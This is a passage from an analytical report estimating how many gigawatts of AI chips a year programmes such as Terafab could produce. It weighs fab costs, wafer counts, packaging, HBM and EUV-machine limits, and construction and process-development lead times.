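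The two answers look fairly close, but they involve building different mixes of memory and logic factories. About three quarters of the money goes to memory at Bernstein's single price, while four fifths goes to logic at the Tom's Hardware prices.

UBS's inferred plant, scaled up to $1 trillion, happens to give about 103 gigawatts a year at Patel's ratios, and memory sets that limit. That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because UBS's plant has more logic capacity than its memory capacity can match.

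The next table adds Bernstein's wafer counts, treating the memory figure as monthly. The total is about 215,000 wafers per gigawatt, of which 25,000 are logic wafers.

| Wafers per gigawatt | Price of fabs | Cost of a terawatt a year | $1 trillion buys | $7 trillion buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | Bernstein | $13.5 trillion | 74 GW a year | 520 GW a year |
| Patel | Tom's Hardware | $9.5 trillion | 105 GW a year | 740 GW a year |
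| Bernstein, upper estimate | Bernstein | $12.5 trillion | 80 GW a year | 560 GW a year |
| Bernstein, upper estimate | Tom's Hardware | $5.2 trillion | 190 GW a year | 1,330 GW a year |

Bernstein's lower estimate, $5 trillion for a terawatt, would put the $1 trillion programme at about 200 gigawatts a year.

All these figures leave out packaging and assume every fab runs at full capacity all year. Tom's Hardware estimates that packaging plants for a terawatt would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, at $2 billion to $3.5 billion per phase. If they cost $900 billion, packaging would add $0.9 billion per gigawatt and reduce the 105 gigawatts to 96. Running the fabs at 90% of capacity would reduce that by another 10%.

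Even 74 gigawatts a year would be nearly four times the roughly 20 gigawatts of AI chips that the world was producing annually when Terafab launched. The programme's fabs would handle 1.4 million to 2 million wafers a month, between 29% and 40% of the world's present capacity for memory and advanced logic. The programme would also have to find enough machines to buy, including about 260 to 370 EUV machines at Patel's ratio of three and a half per gigawatt.

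Terafab's million wafers a month would cost about $540 billion at Tom's Hardware's prices and $700 billion at Bernstein's. SpaceX's tax filing mentions at most $119 billion, so either the later phases will need several times that amount, or SpaceX expects to build fabs far more cheaply than anyone has so far.

### What $7 trillion would buy

If the $7 trillion reported for Altman went entirely to fabs, it would buy enough capacity to make 520 to 740 gigawatts of chips a year using Patel's wafer counts, which is well below Musk's target of a terawatt. Using Bernstein's wafer counts and the Tom's Hardware prices, it would exceed that target by a third.

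The 36 fabs in Altman's plan would cost $0.7 trillion to $1.1 trillion. If that money were divided sensibly between logic and memory, they would supply roughly 52 to 116 gigawatts of AI chips a year. His later aim of 52 gigawatts a year would need $0.5 trillion to $0.7 trillion of fabs by the same conversion, so the two are closer in scale than they appear from the headline figures.

### Which assumptions move the answer most

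Take the 105 gigawatts as the starting point and change one assumption at a time.

| Change | $1 trillion then buys |
|---|---|
| 25,000 logic wafers per gigawatt instead of 61,000 | 199 GW a year |
| Memory fabs at $40 billion instead of $20 billion | 88 GW a year |
| Memory capacity at Bernstein's price | 57 GW a year |
| Logic yield of 50% where the wafer count assumed 70% | 80 GW a year |

The number of logic wafers per gigawatt matters most here, and the sources disagree on it more than on any other number. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* partly explains Patel's high count. The Rubin generation uses TSMC's 3 nm process for its CPUs and for optical networking chips, as well as for its main processors. Bernstein included the CPUs but not the networking. Networking would have to use more silicon than the main processors to close the gap between the two counts, which seems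 unlikely. The former ASML engineer allowed for some networking and still got no more than 30,000 wafers per gigawatt.

Recent production gives a rough check. By Epoch AI's estimates, the supply of advanced logic was about 360,000 wafers a month. The four largest US designers used about a tenth of that, or about 430,000 wafers a year. Dividing by world output of about 20 gigawatts gives about 22,000 wafers per gigawatt. This suggests that 74 and 105 gigawatts are conservative estimates. It doesn't show that Patel is wrong about Rubin, because the wafer and gigawatt figures don't cover quite the same companies or months, and most of the chips were Blackwell or earlier.

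The same change matters much less at Bernstein's price for fabs, raising 74 gigawatts to only 88, because memory then takes most of the money regardless of the logic count. An analyst should therefore settle the price of memory capacity before spending much time on the logic count. The $20 billion that Tom's Hardware uses for a memory fab is a minimum, so the true figure probably lies between the first and third rows of the table.

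Yield would have the opposite effect for a newcomer, because published wafer counts assume the yields of established chipmakers. If the newcomer's logic yield were 50% instead of 70%, and its memory yield were lower in the same proportion, the 105 gigawatts would drop to 75.

#### More efficient chips

Better chips mostly won't make a terawatt cheaper, because the target is in watts and a more efficient generation only gets more computing out of the same terawatt.

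A gigawatt takes fewer wafers when each die draws more power, because it then powers fewer dies. Rack counts can exaggerate this drop. A terawatt powers 8.3 million Blackwell racks at 120 kilowatts each, but only 1.7 million Rubin Ultra racks at 600 kilowatts each. Each Rubin Ultra rack holds far more dies, so the total number of dies falls only from 1.2 billion to 960 million.

The number of wafers needed to meet a power target depends on the rated power of each rack. Bernstein's March estimate reportedly used 120 kilowatts for a Rubin rack. In a June note, of which a third party has posted a copy, Rasgon (2026) rated it at 220 kilowatts. If the rack holds the same processors, the higher rating means that a terawatt would need 45% fewer racks and 45% fewer wafers. Terafab also plans to make processors for robots, which would probably need more silicon per gigawatt than data-centre chips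 because they run cooler.

A target is much easier to reach if it is set in computing instead of power, because newer chips do more computing per watt. The former ASML engineer puts Nvidia's H100 at about 1.4 trillion FLOP per second per watt, Blackwell at 7.5 trillion and Rubin at 22 trillion to 28 trillion. That is a more than fifteenfold improvement in four years, although about half of it came from switching to less precise numbers. The engineer supposes that efficiency will improve another 10 to 30 times over the next decade. If so, 30 to 100 gigawatts of future chips would do the work of a terawatt of today's, and the $1 trillion programme could make that many in a year.

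This effect is far larger than any in the table, but also the most speculative. AI chips have already gone from 16-bit numbers to 4-bit ones, and they can't repeat that step many more times. The gain would not be unique to the programme either, since TSMC's other customers would also get more efficient chips over the same decade. An analyst can credit the programme with 74 to 105 gigawatts a year of whatever chips are current when its fabs open, but should apply the same efficiency to everyone else's gigawatts.

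## Find the scarcest input: packaging, memory or lithography machines

The $1 trillion example programme can pay for fabs that would make 74 to 105 gigawatts of AI chips a year. Each processor also needs packaging, though, and the fabs need machines that very few companies can build. The input in shortest supply limits the total:

output = the smallest value, across all inputs, of (supply of the input ÷ amount needed per gigawatt)

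Suppose the world can make enough logic for 30 gigawatts of AI chips in some year, enough memory for 24 and enough packaging for 20. Packaging then limits output to 20 gigawatts, and another logic fab would not raise it. Adding 8 gigawatts of packaging capacity would raise output by only 4 gigawatts, to 24, because memory would then be the limit.

Shortages attract investment, and the inputs that are quickest to expand stop being scarce first. So after a few years, the scarcest input tends to be the one that takes longest to expand. A programme that starts in January 2027 won't open its fabs for years, so its planners should prepare for what will be scarce when they open.

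### What AI chips used in 2025

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's packaging, memory and advanced logic went to the four largest US designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) in 2025. It started with chip sales, estimated from company accounts and analysts' reports, and added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold. It then dated the demand for each component some weeks earlier, because fabs make the parts well before the chip is sold. Finally, it used each chip's die size, yield, packages per wafer and memory capacity to convert chip counts into logic wafers, packaging wafers and dollars of HBM.

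Total supply was harder to estimate because chipmakers publish little data on it. For logic, Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer ($20,000 at 3 nm), then used TSMC's market share to scale the result up to the whole market. For packaging, it used trade estimates of TSMC's capacity at the end of each year and assumed steady growth in between. For HBM, it used Micron's figures for the size of the market. Epoch AI estimated that the supply available for 2025's chips was 3.2 million to 3.5 million logic wafers, 580,000 to 625,000 packaging wafers and about $31.6 billion of HBM.

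Nearly every number in this calculation is uncertain, so Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a value for each uncertain number from a plausible range and calculates the shares. Epoch AI does this 10,000 times for its components explorer and reports the range that contains the middle 90% of the results.

The four designers used more than 90% of packaging and HBM but only about 12% of advanced logic. In May 2026, Epoch AI gave slightly lower figures of roughly 80% to 85% for packaging and 11% for logic.

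A high share doesn't prove that an input is scarce. HBM and CoWoS packaging have few uses besides AI chips, so AI would account for most of both even in a glut. The designers' share of HBM also rose partly because other buyers left the market. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China in December 2024, just before new American export controls cut off those sales. The low share of logic is more informative, because it means AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers, without waiting for new fabs.

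### How the shortage moved in 2025 and 2026

Packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC raised its CoWoS packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, and Epoch AI expects 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, still described this capacity as "extremely tight" in July 2026. Outside packaging firms are now expanding too.

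Memory became the tighter limit during 2025. Newer processors carry much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, while the earlier H200 has 141. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from about half of the four designers' spending on chip components at the start of 2024 to about two thirds by the end of 2025, while logic stayed at 13% to 14%, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. SK Hynix expects it to last through 2030, although a memory maker negotiating long contracts has an interest in saying so. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's production lines and even its EUV machines, which is better evidence because they would be risking their own money.

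Replacing HBM with ordinary DRAM would provide about four times as many bits per wafer, but it would make AI chips much slower. By Patel's figures, one stack of the HBM that Nvidia's Rubin uses moves about 2.5 terabytes a second through 11 to 13 mm of the processor's edge. Ordinary DRAM moves 64 to 128 gigabytes a second through the same space, 20 to 40 times less, so the processor would be idle most of the time. Some users might accept slower, cheaper AI, but Patel points out that AI companies could already offer this with HBM and mostly don't, because the customers who pay most want speed.

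Advanced logic is now scarce too. Rubin moved Nvidia's main processors to 3 nm, where they compete with Apple's chips for capacity. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS were all still in short supply. Wei said in July that the gap in advanced capacity was far larger than outsiders imagined (TechNews, *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景*, 2026). TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target. It has made an exception for 3 nm and plans new fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan (UDN, *供不應求 台積電3奈米全球大擴產 衝刺先進封裝*).

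At the end of 2026 packaging, memory and logic are all in short supply, and it is hard to say which is scarcest. This matters less for a long programme, because packaging plants are relatively simple and can expand within a year or two, while new logic and memory fabs both depend on EUV machines. Patel expects these machines to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029, about when the example programme's first fabs could open.

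### What is inside an EUV machine

An EUV machine prints using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. To make this light, the machine drops tiny beads of molten tin and hits each one with a laser three times. The first two pulses spread the bead into the right shape, and the third, much stronger, makes the tin give off EUV light. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors instead of lenses. Patel says each machine has about 18 mirrors. Each mirror is coated with many extremely thin layers, and a small flaw in its coating or curve can spoil the image.

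The mirrors send the light to the mask and then on to the wafer. The mask and the wafer sit on separate moving stages. As the machine scans one area of 26 by 33 mm, the stages accelerate in opposite directions at around nine times gravity. Then the wafer shifts to the next area, and the machine repeats the scan dozens of times to cover the whole wafer. Covering the whole wafer once counts as one exposure. Each new layer must land within about 3 nanometres of the one below, so each moving part has to be accurate to less than a nanometre.

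ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands. Its subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, the mask stage comes from Connecticut, and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people, all highly specialised, work on the mirrors at Zeiss. These companies in turn rely on more than ten thousand suppliers. ASML tests each finished machine, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes, then rebuilds and retests it there, which takes many months.

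Each machine costs $300 million to $400 million, so the machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips a year cost about $1.2 billion. Patel estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion. Buyers could easily afford to pay more for the machines, but ASML and its suppliers can't quickly make more of them.

### Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year

Patel estimates how many AI chips the world's EUV machines could make by 2030:

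1. A gigawatt of Rubin chips needs 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, each with about 20 EUV exposures, which makes 1.1 million. The 5 nm and memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
2. A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time. Over 8,760 hours that comes to about 590,000 exposures a year.
3. Two million divided by 590,000 is 3.4, which Patel rounds up to three and a half machines per gigawatt a year.
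4. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 machines in early 2026. Patel expected ASML to add about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to 100 in 2030, for a total of about 700.
5. At three and a half machines per gigawatt, 700 machines can make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year, if they make nothing else.

The first step also explains why memory needs less EUV capacity than its share of wafers suggests. If a 5 nm wafer takes about 15 exposures, roughly 800,000 exposures remain for 170,000 memory wafers, or nearly five each. Memory therefore accounts for about three quarters of the wafers but only about 40% of the EUV exposures.

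The industry could reach the 200-gigawatt rate once all the machines delivered in 2030 are running. Output during 2030 would be lower, because machines delivered that year take months to install. The 600 or so machines delivered by the end of 2029 could support at most about 170 gigawatts.

The most doubtful number is 75 wafers an hour. ASML rates its current model, the NXE:3800E, at 230 an hour. At that speed a gigawatt would need little more than one machine, and the ceiling would be over 600 gigawatts. Much of the gap probably exists because demanding layers need more light than a standard rating assumes and because older machines are slower.

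Actual production supports a speed much closer to Patel's figure than to 230 wafers an hour. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers made about 445,000 wafers at 3 nm and 640,000 at 5 nm in the last quarter of 2025. With 20 exposures per 3 nm wafer and 15 per 5 nm wafer, that is about 74 million exposures a year. A fleet of 275 machines can do about 163 million a year at Patel's speed, so these two processes would use 45% of its capacity and leave the rest for memory, 2 nm and other work. At 230 wafers an hour, they would use only 15%. Chipmakers are trying to order machines for 2030, which they would be unlikely to do if most of the machines they own were idle.

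### ASML's latest plans

ASML may grow its output faster than Patel thought possible in March 2026, when he expected it to make a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, even with very aggressive expansion. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, planned to increase capacity by 30% for 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) calculates that these increases would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, which would pass Patel's figure two years early.

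ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said on 14 October that even two increases of 30% would fall short of demand and that "we have to do more", according to *ASML Holding NV* (2026), a transcript of the company's third-quarter results interview. ASML is looking for ways to raise output further, especially from 2028, but has given no new target. Its customers are already placing orders for 2028, and some want machines for 2029 and 2030.

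The planned increases are fairly believable because ASML intends to build the extra machines at its existing sites without new clean rooms, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Much larger increases would probably require new buildings as well as more specialists. Zeiss would also have to supply enough mirrors. At 18 per machine, 65 machines a year need about 1,200 and 110 need about 2,000.

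If ASML makes 85 machines in 2027 and 110 a year after that, the world will have about 755 by the end of 2030, and the ceiling will rise only from 200 to about 215 gigawatts. If production instead grows 30% every year, the total will be about 860 machines and the ceiling about 245 gigawatts. Faster expansion makes a limited difference by 2030 because machines delivered by the end of 2027 will make up about half of either total.

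### How many machines the proposals need

The example programme needs 260 to 370 EUV machines, which would cost roughly $80 billion to $150 billion at Patel's prices, or at most 15% of the budget. But ASML has agreed higher prices with its main customers, which will take full effect from 2028.

Getting the lithography machines delivered is much harder. Even if ASML sold the programme every machine it made from January 2027, and its output levelled off at 110 a year, the programme would not have 260 machines until about August 2029, or 370 until about August 2030. TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Intel would get none in the meantime.

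A quarter of ASML's output would be a very large share for a newcomer. It would give the programme about 104 lithography machines by the end of 2030, enough for 30 gigawatts of chips a year. Most of the fab capacity that the $1 trillion could buy would then have no lithography machines. The programme might get a larger share by paying in advance for new production lines at ASML and Zeiss, but those lines would take years to produce anything.

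Terafab has reportedly discussed a volume of a million wafers a month with suppliers. That would require about 190 EUV machines, at 20 exposures for each of the 300,000 logic wafers and five for each of the 700,000 memory wafers. If ASML's output levels off at 110 machines a year, it would make about 525 from 2027 to 2031, and Terafab would need more than a third of them to be ready by 2032. It might need fewer if it bought memory instead of making it. TechInsights' *Terafab's Memory Wall* (2026) treats memory as the project's open question and examines both partnering with one of the three HBM makers and developing memory in-house.

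Making a terawatt of AI chips a year requires about 3,500 lithography machines. ASML would take 54 years to build that many at its 2026 rate, or 32 years at 110 a year.

#### Why Tom's Hardware gets 12,600 machines and 70 years

Tom's Hardware gave a much larger estimate of 12,600 lithography machines for Terafab's terawatt, assuming 126 logic fabs with 100 machines each. ASML shipped 179 machines of the relevant types in 2025, and at that rate it would need 70 years to supply them.

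The estimates differ mainly because the 12,600 machines include older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines as well as EUV machines. DUV machines use light of a longer wavelength, and fabs print most layers with them. Of the 179 machines shipped in 2025, 131 were advanced DUV machines. However, the 12,600 estimate leaves out memory, which Patel's includes. The 126 fabs also include a second allowance for failed chips. Without it, there would be 105 fabs needing 10,500 machines, or 59 years of shipments at the 2025 rate.

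A hundred machines per fab is probably too many. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month needs only about eight EUV machines at Patel's rates. The other 92 machines would each need to expose only about 15 wafers an hour to cover the remaining 50 or so layers. ASML plans to introduce a DUV model rated at 330 an hour in 2027. Actual speeds are well below rated ones, as with EUV, but that would not easily explain a gap of more than twenty times.

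The 70-year estimate also assumes that ASML never makes more machines per year than it did in 2025. If DUV output follows the same planned increases as EUV, ASML will make about 330 machines of both types in 2028. At that rate, making 12,600 would take 38 years, which is still far too long for any plan with a target in the 2030s. Patel's calculation is a better starting point for an analyst who wants to change an assumption, because it includes how much work each machine does.

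### Can the industry get past the ceiling?

#### Taking capacity from phones and PCs

AI companies can outbid phone and PC makers for existing capacity, but this would only bring actual output closer to Patel's ceiling, which already assumes that AI gets every machine. If half the machines were still used for other products in 2030, the 215 gigawatts would fall to about 108.

TSMC's results suggest that phones and PCs still use some capacity that could move to AI chips, although Patel argued in March that they had almost none left to give up. Smartphones brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphone revenue grew by 10% from the quarter before, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68%. If revenue roughly tracks capacity, moving all smartphone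 capacity to high-performance computing would give it a one-time increase of less than a third.

Memory has more supply that could be diverted to AI, because phones, PCs and other consumer devices still use over half of it. Patel expects high memory prices to cut phone sales from 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027. However, memory use would fall by less than phone sales, because the cheap phones that disappear first contain the least memory. HBM also needs about four times as much wafer area per bit as phone memory, so phone makers have to give up about four gigabytes for every gigabyte of HBM gained.

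#### Older machines and older fabs

According to Malik's *The Future Of EUV*, every process below 7 nm needs EUV. Chinese fabs make 7 nm chips without it by using DUV machines to expose the finest layers several times, each time printing part of the pattern. The extra exposures add cost and create more chances of misalignment. The industry would also still depend on ASML, which supplied the DUV machines for all of China's 7 nm capacity. ASML can make about 130 advanced DUV machines in 2026 and plans to increase output by the same percentages as for EUV, but it expects to fall short of demand for DUV machines too.

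Patel's interviewer suggested using existing 7 nm fabs. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, does 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and the much newer B100 does only about three times as many. Part of that gain came from design improvements that engineers could also make at 7 nm. The interviewer therefore argued that the old fabs might add 50 or 100 gigawatts.

Patel replied that raw speed understates the difference. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second inside a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in a rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. Older processes fit less computing on each chip, so more data must cross the slow connections. He cited the roughly twentyfold gap between Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell when they serve certain models.

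That comparison doesn't quite support his point, because Hopper and Blackwell use nearly the same manufacturing process. Most of the gap must come from design, packaging and networking, and engineers could apply some of those improvements to 7 nm chips. Huawei already puts two older dies in one package. Patel thinks the industry might return to 7 nm if computing becomes valuable enough. But the chips would still need HBM, and TSMC has begun using its 7 nm and 5 nm capacity to support 3 nm production. Old fabs could add some capacity, but probably well under the interviewer's 100 gigawatts.

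#### Faster machines

Patel deliberately ignored improvements in machine speed, so his ceiling is probably too low. ASML's next model, due in 2027, will handle 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, a gain of 13%. ASML will make few of them that year, so most of the effect will come in 2028 or later. Upgrades to existing machines raise output sooner because they need no new fab space. They were the main reason ASML's third-quarter revenue from servicing and upgrading machines was €400 million above its forecast.

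Newer processes may need more EUV exposures per wafer, which would offset some of this gain. High-NA machines, a newer EUV type that prints finer detail, could reduce the number again by replacing several exposures with one. Intel already uses them for some layers of one family of processors, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). But Samsung does not plan to use them in volume production until 2028, and TSMC until around 2030, so they are unlikely to change the total much before then.

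The table combines these possibilities. It includes an average of 100 wafers an hour in place of 75, as an illustration rather than a forecast. It also includes Bernstein's wafer counts, with the memory count taken as monthly because no other reading fits Bernstein's number of fabs. With those counts, a gigawatt needs about 25,000 logic wafers with 20 exposures each and 190,000 memory wafers with nearly five each, or about 1.4 million exposures instead of 2 million. Every row assumes that all EUV machines make AI chips.

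| Assumptions for the end of 2030 | EUV machines | Machines per gigawatt | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel in March 2026 | 700 | 3.50 | 200 GW a year |
| ASML's planned increases, then 110 machines a year | 755 | 3.50 | 215 GW a year |
| ASML grows 30% every year | 860 | 3.50 | 245 GW a year |
| 110 machines a year, average of 100 wafers an hour | 755 | 2.63 | 290 GW a year |
| 110 machines a year, Bernstein's wafer counts | 755 | 2.45 | 310 GW a year |
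| 30% growth, 100 wafers an hour and Bernstein's counts | 860 | 1.84 | 470 GW a year |

The wafer count and the machines' speed both matter more here than ASML's expansion after 2028. Even the most favourable row reaches less than half of Musk's terawatt. To make a terawatt of chips a year by then, those 860 machines would have to make only AI chips and average more than 200 wafers an hour, which is close to the rated speed of ASML's current model.

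## Estimate when new factories would deliver: construction, process development and workers

Even a programme with every lithography machine it needed would have to wait for its fabs to be built and brought into production. Published estimates of that wait range from under two years to seven, mostly because they measure different periods. Some count from the start of construction and others from when money is committed, and some end with the first wafers while others end at full output.

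### From empty land to full output

A new fab goes through five stages:

1. Permits and design take 6 to 13 months in Taiwan and 14 to 20 in the United States. These figures come from Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, and appear in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*.
2. Building the shell and the cleanroom, a hall with air filtered free of dust, takes another 13 months in Taiwan and 24 in the United States.
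3. Workers install about 2,000 machines. Each has around 50 connections for power, gases, chemicals and so on, or 100,000 in all.
4. Engineers qualify the fab. They run test wafers until the machines together make working chips consistently, and they stress finished chips to find out whether they will last.
5. The fab increases its wafer starts and reduces its defects until it reaches full output. C. C. Wei of TSMC allows one to two years for this, after two to three years of building, according to SemiWiki, a site about the chip industry.

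Some of these stages overlap. In Exyte's American schedule, construction starts in month 14, when design work may continue for another six months. Companies also order machines well before the building is ready, because delivery takes 12 to 18 months by Epoch AI's estimate.

However, the machines can't go in until the cleanroom is clean. TSMC's budget for a proposed fab in Brazos County, Texas, follows this order. According to the Tom's Hardware article *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*, TSMC would spend $8.6 billion on buildings from 2027 to 2029 and $14 billion on machinery and equipment from 2029 to 2032. The spending would overlap only in 2029, and about 65% of the equipment money would be spent in 2030.

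Money shortens some stages more than others. Construction crews work around the clock in Taiwan but not in the United States, where a rich client could presumably pay for night shifts. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* recommends making parts of the building elsewhere and assembling them on site. It also describes a fab project that saved eight weeks by monitoring its progress centrally, which is useful but small on a schedule of several years.

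Other steps have a minimum duration. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists curing concrete, trial runs of new equipment and reliability tests. Whatever the budget, a chip that has to last for years needs weeks or months of testing, even under harsh conditions.

American permits are harder to predict. *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that air-pollution and hazardous-waste rules were the main causes of delay before 2022. Federal money can also trigger a wider environmental review. Such reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, according to Epoch AI, which expects them to matter less now. The United States has since exempted some fabs from these reviews, and companies can apply for permits before raising the money.

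### What the published lead times measure

Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years and a new advanced fab takes four to five. An upgrade requires only delivering the machines, installing them and reaching good yield. For a new fab, Epoch AI starts with two and a half to three years of construction and adds time for permits and preparation. It counts from when investors can credibly promise the money to somewhere between the first chips and full capacity, and acknowledges that this end point is vague. The estimate leaves out the time needed to train workers.

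The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of evidence by an international group of experts, puts the time to build a fab at three to five years, which matches Wei's two stages combined. Epoch AI's range is in the upper half of that span, as expected for an estimate that includes permits.

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has the largest set of actual dates. The study covers about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, 682 days passed between the start of construction and the start of production. Japan was fastest, with an average of 584 days, and Taiwan averaged 654. In the United States, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s.

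A fab's size made surprisingly little difference to how long it took to build. Fabs that could start at least 100,000 wafers a month took between 655 and 731 days on average, depending on the region, so a programme probably wouldn't lose much time by building large fabs. However, the sample includes many older and simpler fabs, and VerWey's averages leave out the time needed to get permits.

| Estimate | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
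|---|---|---|---|
| Exyte | Permits and design | Building complete | 19 months in Taiwan, 38 in the US |
| VerWey | Construction | First production | 19 months in Japan, 21 in Taiwan, 30 in the US in the 2010s |
| Wei | Construction | Full output | 3–5 years |
| Epoch AI | Credible commitment of money | Between first chips and full output | 4–5 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Not specified | Not specified | 3–5 years |

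If work on Terafab's main fab began on 1 December 2026 and went at the average American pace of the 2010s, production would start in June 2029. Terafab's target of the third quarter of 2028 would require roughly the average Japanese pace.

### Fabs with known dates

TSMC announced its Arizona site in 2020, and the first fab there began commercial production in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to the news service Focus Taiwan. That took between four and five years, including a delay of about a year. TrendForce noted at the time that Intel's Ohio site and Samsung's Texas site had also fallen behind schedule.

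Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the first Arizona fab was already profitable but still increasing its output. By December it was supplying Apple with 100 million chips a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). TSMC already ran the fab's 4 nm process in Taiwan, so nearly all of this time went on building, equipping and staffing the fab.

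TSMC's second Arizona fab is expected to take at least 15 months to go from finished building to volume production, even though TSMC already knows the site. The company had completed construction by April 2026, Focus Taiwan reported. In October it was moving machines in and expected volume production from the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned, according to UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*.

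Intel finished the shell of its Fab 62 in Arizona long before it had machines to put inside. Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona* reports that Intel began installing them in October 2026 and expects the fab to operate before the end of 2028. Photographs of a finished building are therefore weak evidence that a fab will soon produce chips, and an order for machines with delivery dates is much better evidence.

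TSMC's proposal for Texas is the closest match to a programme that begins in 2027. Construction would start that year, with commercial production in 2031 and full operation in 2032. TSMC hasn't committed to the site and may be pacing the work to match demand, so a company in a greater hurry might save some time. Still, TSMC is the most experienced builder of advanced fabs, and it is planning on about four years from the start of construction to first output.

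### Developing a manufacturing process, or licensing one

A fab also needs a manufacturing process, the recipe for turning a blank wafer into chips. It specifies thousands of steps, the materials and machine settings for each, and the rules that chip designers must follow. TSMC, Samsung and Intel bring their own processes to a new site, but a newcomer has to develop one or get one from someone else.

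To develop a process, engineers first choose the transistor's structure and materials. They then make test chips, look for defects, change a step and try again until the results are steady enough for customers to design products for the process. The company makes a limited number of these products, a stage called risk production, before it starts volume production.

TSMC's next process, A14, illustrates how long process development takes. In July 2026 a test chip reached close to 90% of its intended performance, and yields on a 256-megabit memory block were also close to 90%, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Risk production was still not due until 2027, and volume production not until 2028. Memory blocks repeat one small pattern many times, so a good yield on them doesn't guarantee a good yield on a large processor.

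Wei said on the same call that developing a process like A14, building capacity for it and ramping it up now takes five to seven years. Much of that time is spent waiting for wafers. An advanced wafer spends 14 to 20 weeks in the fab, so engineers who change an early step and need finished chips to see the effect get about three attempts a year, or 13 to 19 in five years. They can speed up test wafers by moving them ahead of others in the queues, and they can check some changes after only a few steps. A larger budget mainly lets them test more variations in each round, which helps less than more rounds would.

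Customers also add delay. Wei said they need two to three years to design a complex chip for a new process, then one to two more to qualify it and bring it to volume production (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter*). They can do most of the design work while the fab is being built. Negele finds that chip designers could also get from finished design to mass production faster on existing processes if they spent more than now makes commercial sense (*Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline*).

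Wei has an interest in telling newcomers that there are no shortcuts. But TSMC's Texas proposal follows much the same timetable, and TSMC would gain nothing by building its own fabs slowly.

#### What a licence for Intel's 14A would save

A licence for 14A, which Terafab will probably use, would provide the recipe, the list of machines and the design rules. Wei estimates five to seven years with process development and three to five without it, so starting with a finished process saves about two years at TSMC's speed. A newcomer would save more, because TSMC's figure is for a team that has already developed many processes.

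The licensee would still have to build the fab, obtain the machines, train the staff and find out why its own wafers fail. TSMC's first Arizona fab had a proven process and the company's own engineers to install it, which is more than any licence could offer, and it still took more than four years to reach production. Intel also isn't yet making 14A chips in volume. That would delay a fab begun in 2027 unless Intel finishes developing the process by about 2029.

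Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, is the nearest precedent for a newcomer using another company's process. It started from 2 nm technology that IBM had developed in the laboratory, and it sent engineers to New York to work with IBM. It broke ground in Hokkaido in September 2023, made its first working transistors there in July 2025 and was then aiming for volume production in 2027. If it meets that target, it will have taken about five years from its founding, and it will still have to show that it can make chips in large numbers.

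A programme might instead pay an established chipmaker to run its fabs. In its talks with Terafab, TSMC insists on running any shared fab itself, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). Musk had already said that TSMC could sublease part of Terafab but nothing more, which might still let TSMC run that part. If the talks fail over control, that could delay Terafab more than any shortage of money would.

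### Workers

TSMC's unusually detailed Texas application projects 2,099 permanent jobs for one fab. A consultant's model puts construction employment at an average of 9,841 a year from 2027 to 2029, with a peak of 18,134. The table multiplies these figures to cover 37 fabs, the number the example programme could buy at the Tom's Hardware prices, and 100 fabs.

| Workers | One fab | 37 fabs | 100 fabs |
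|---|---|---|---|
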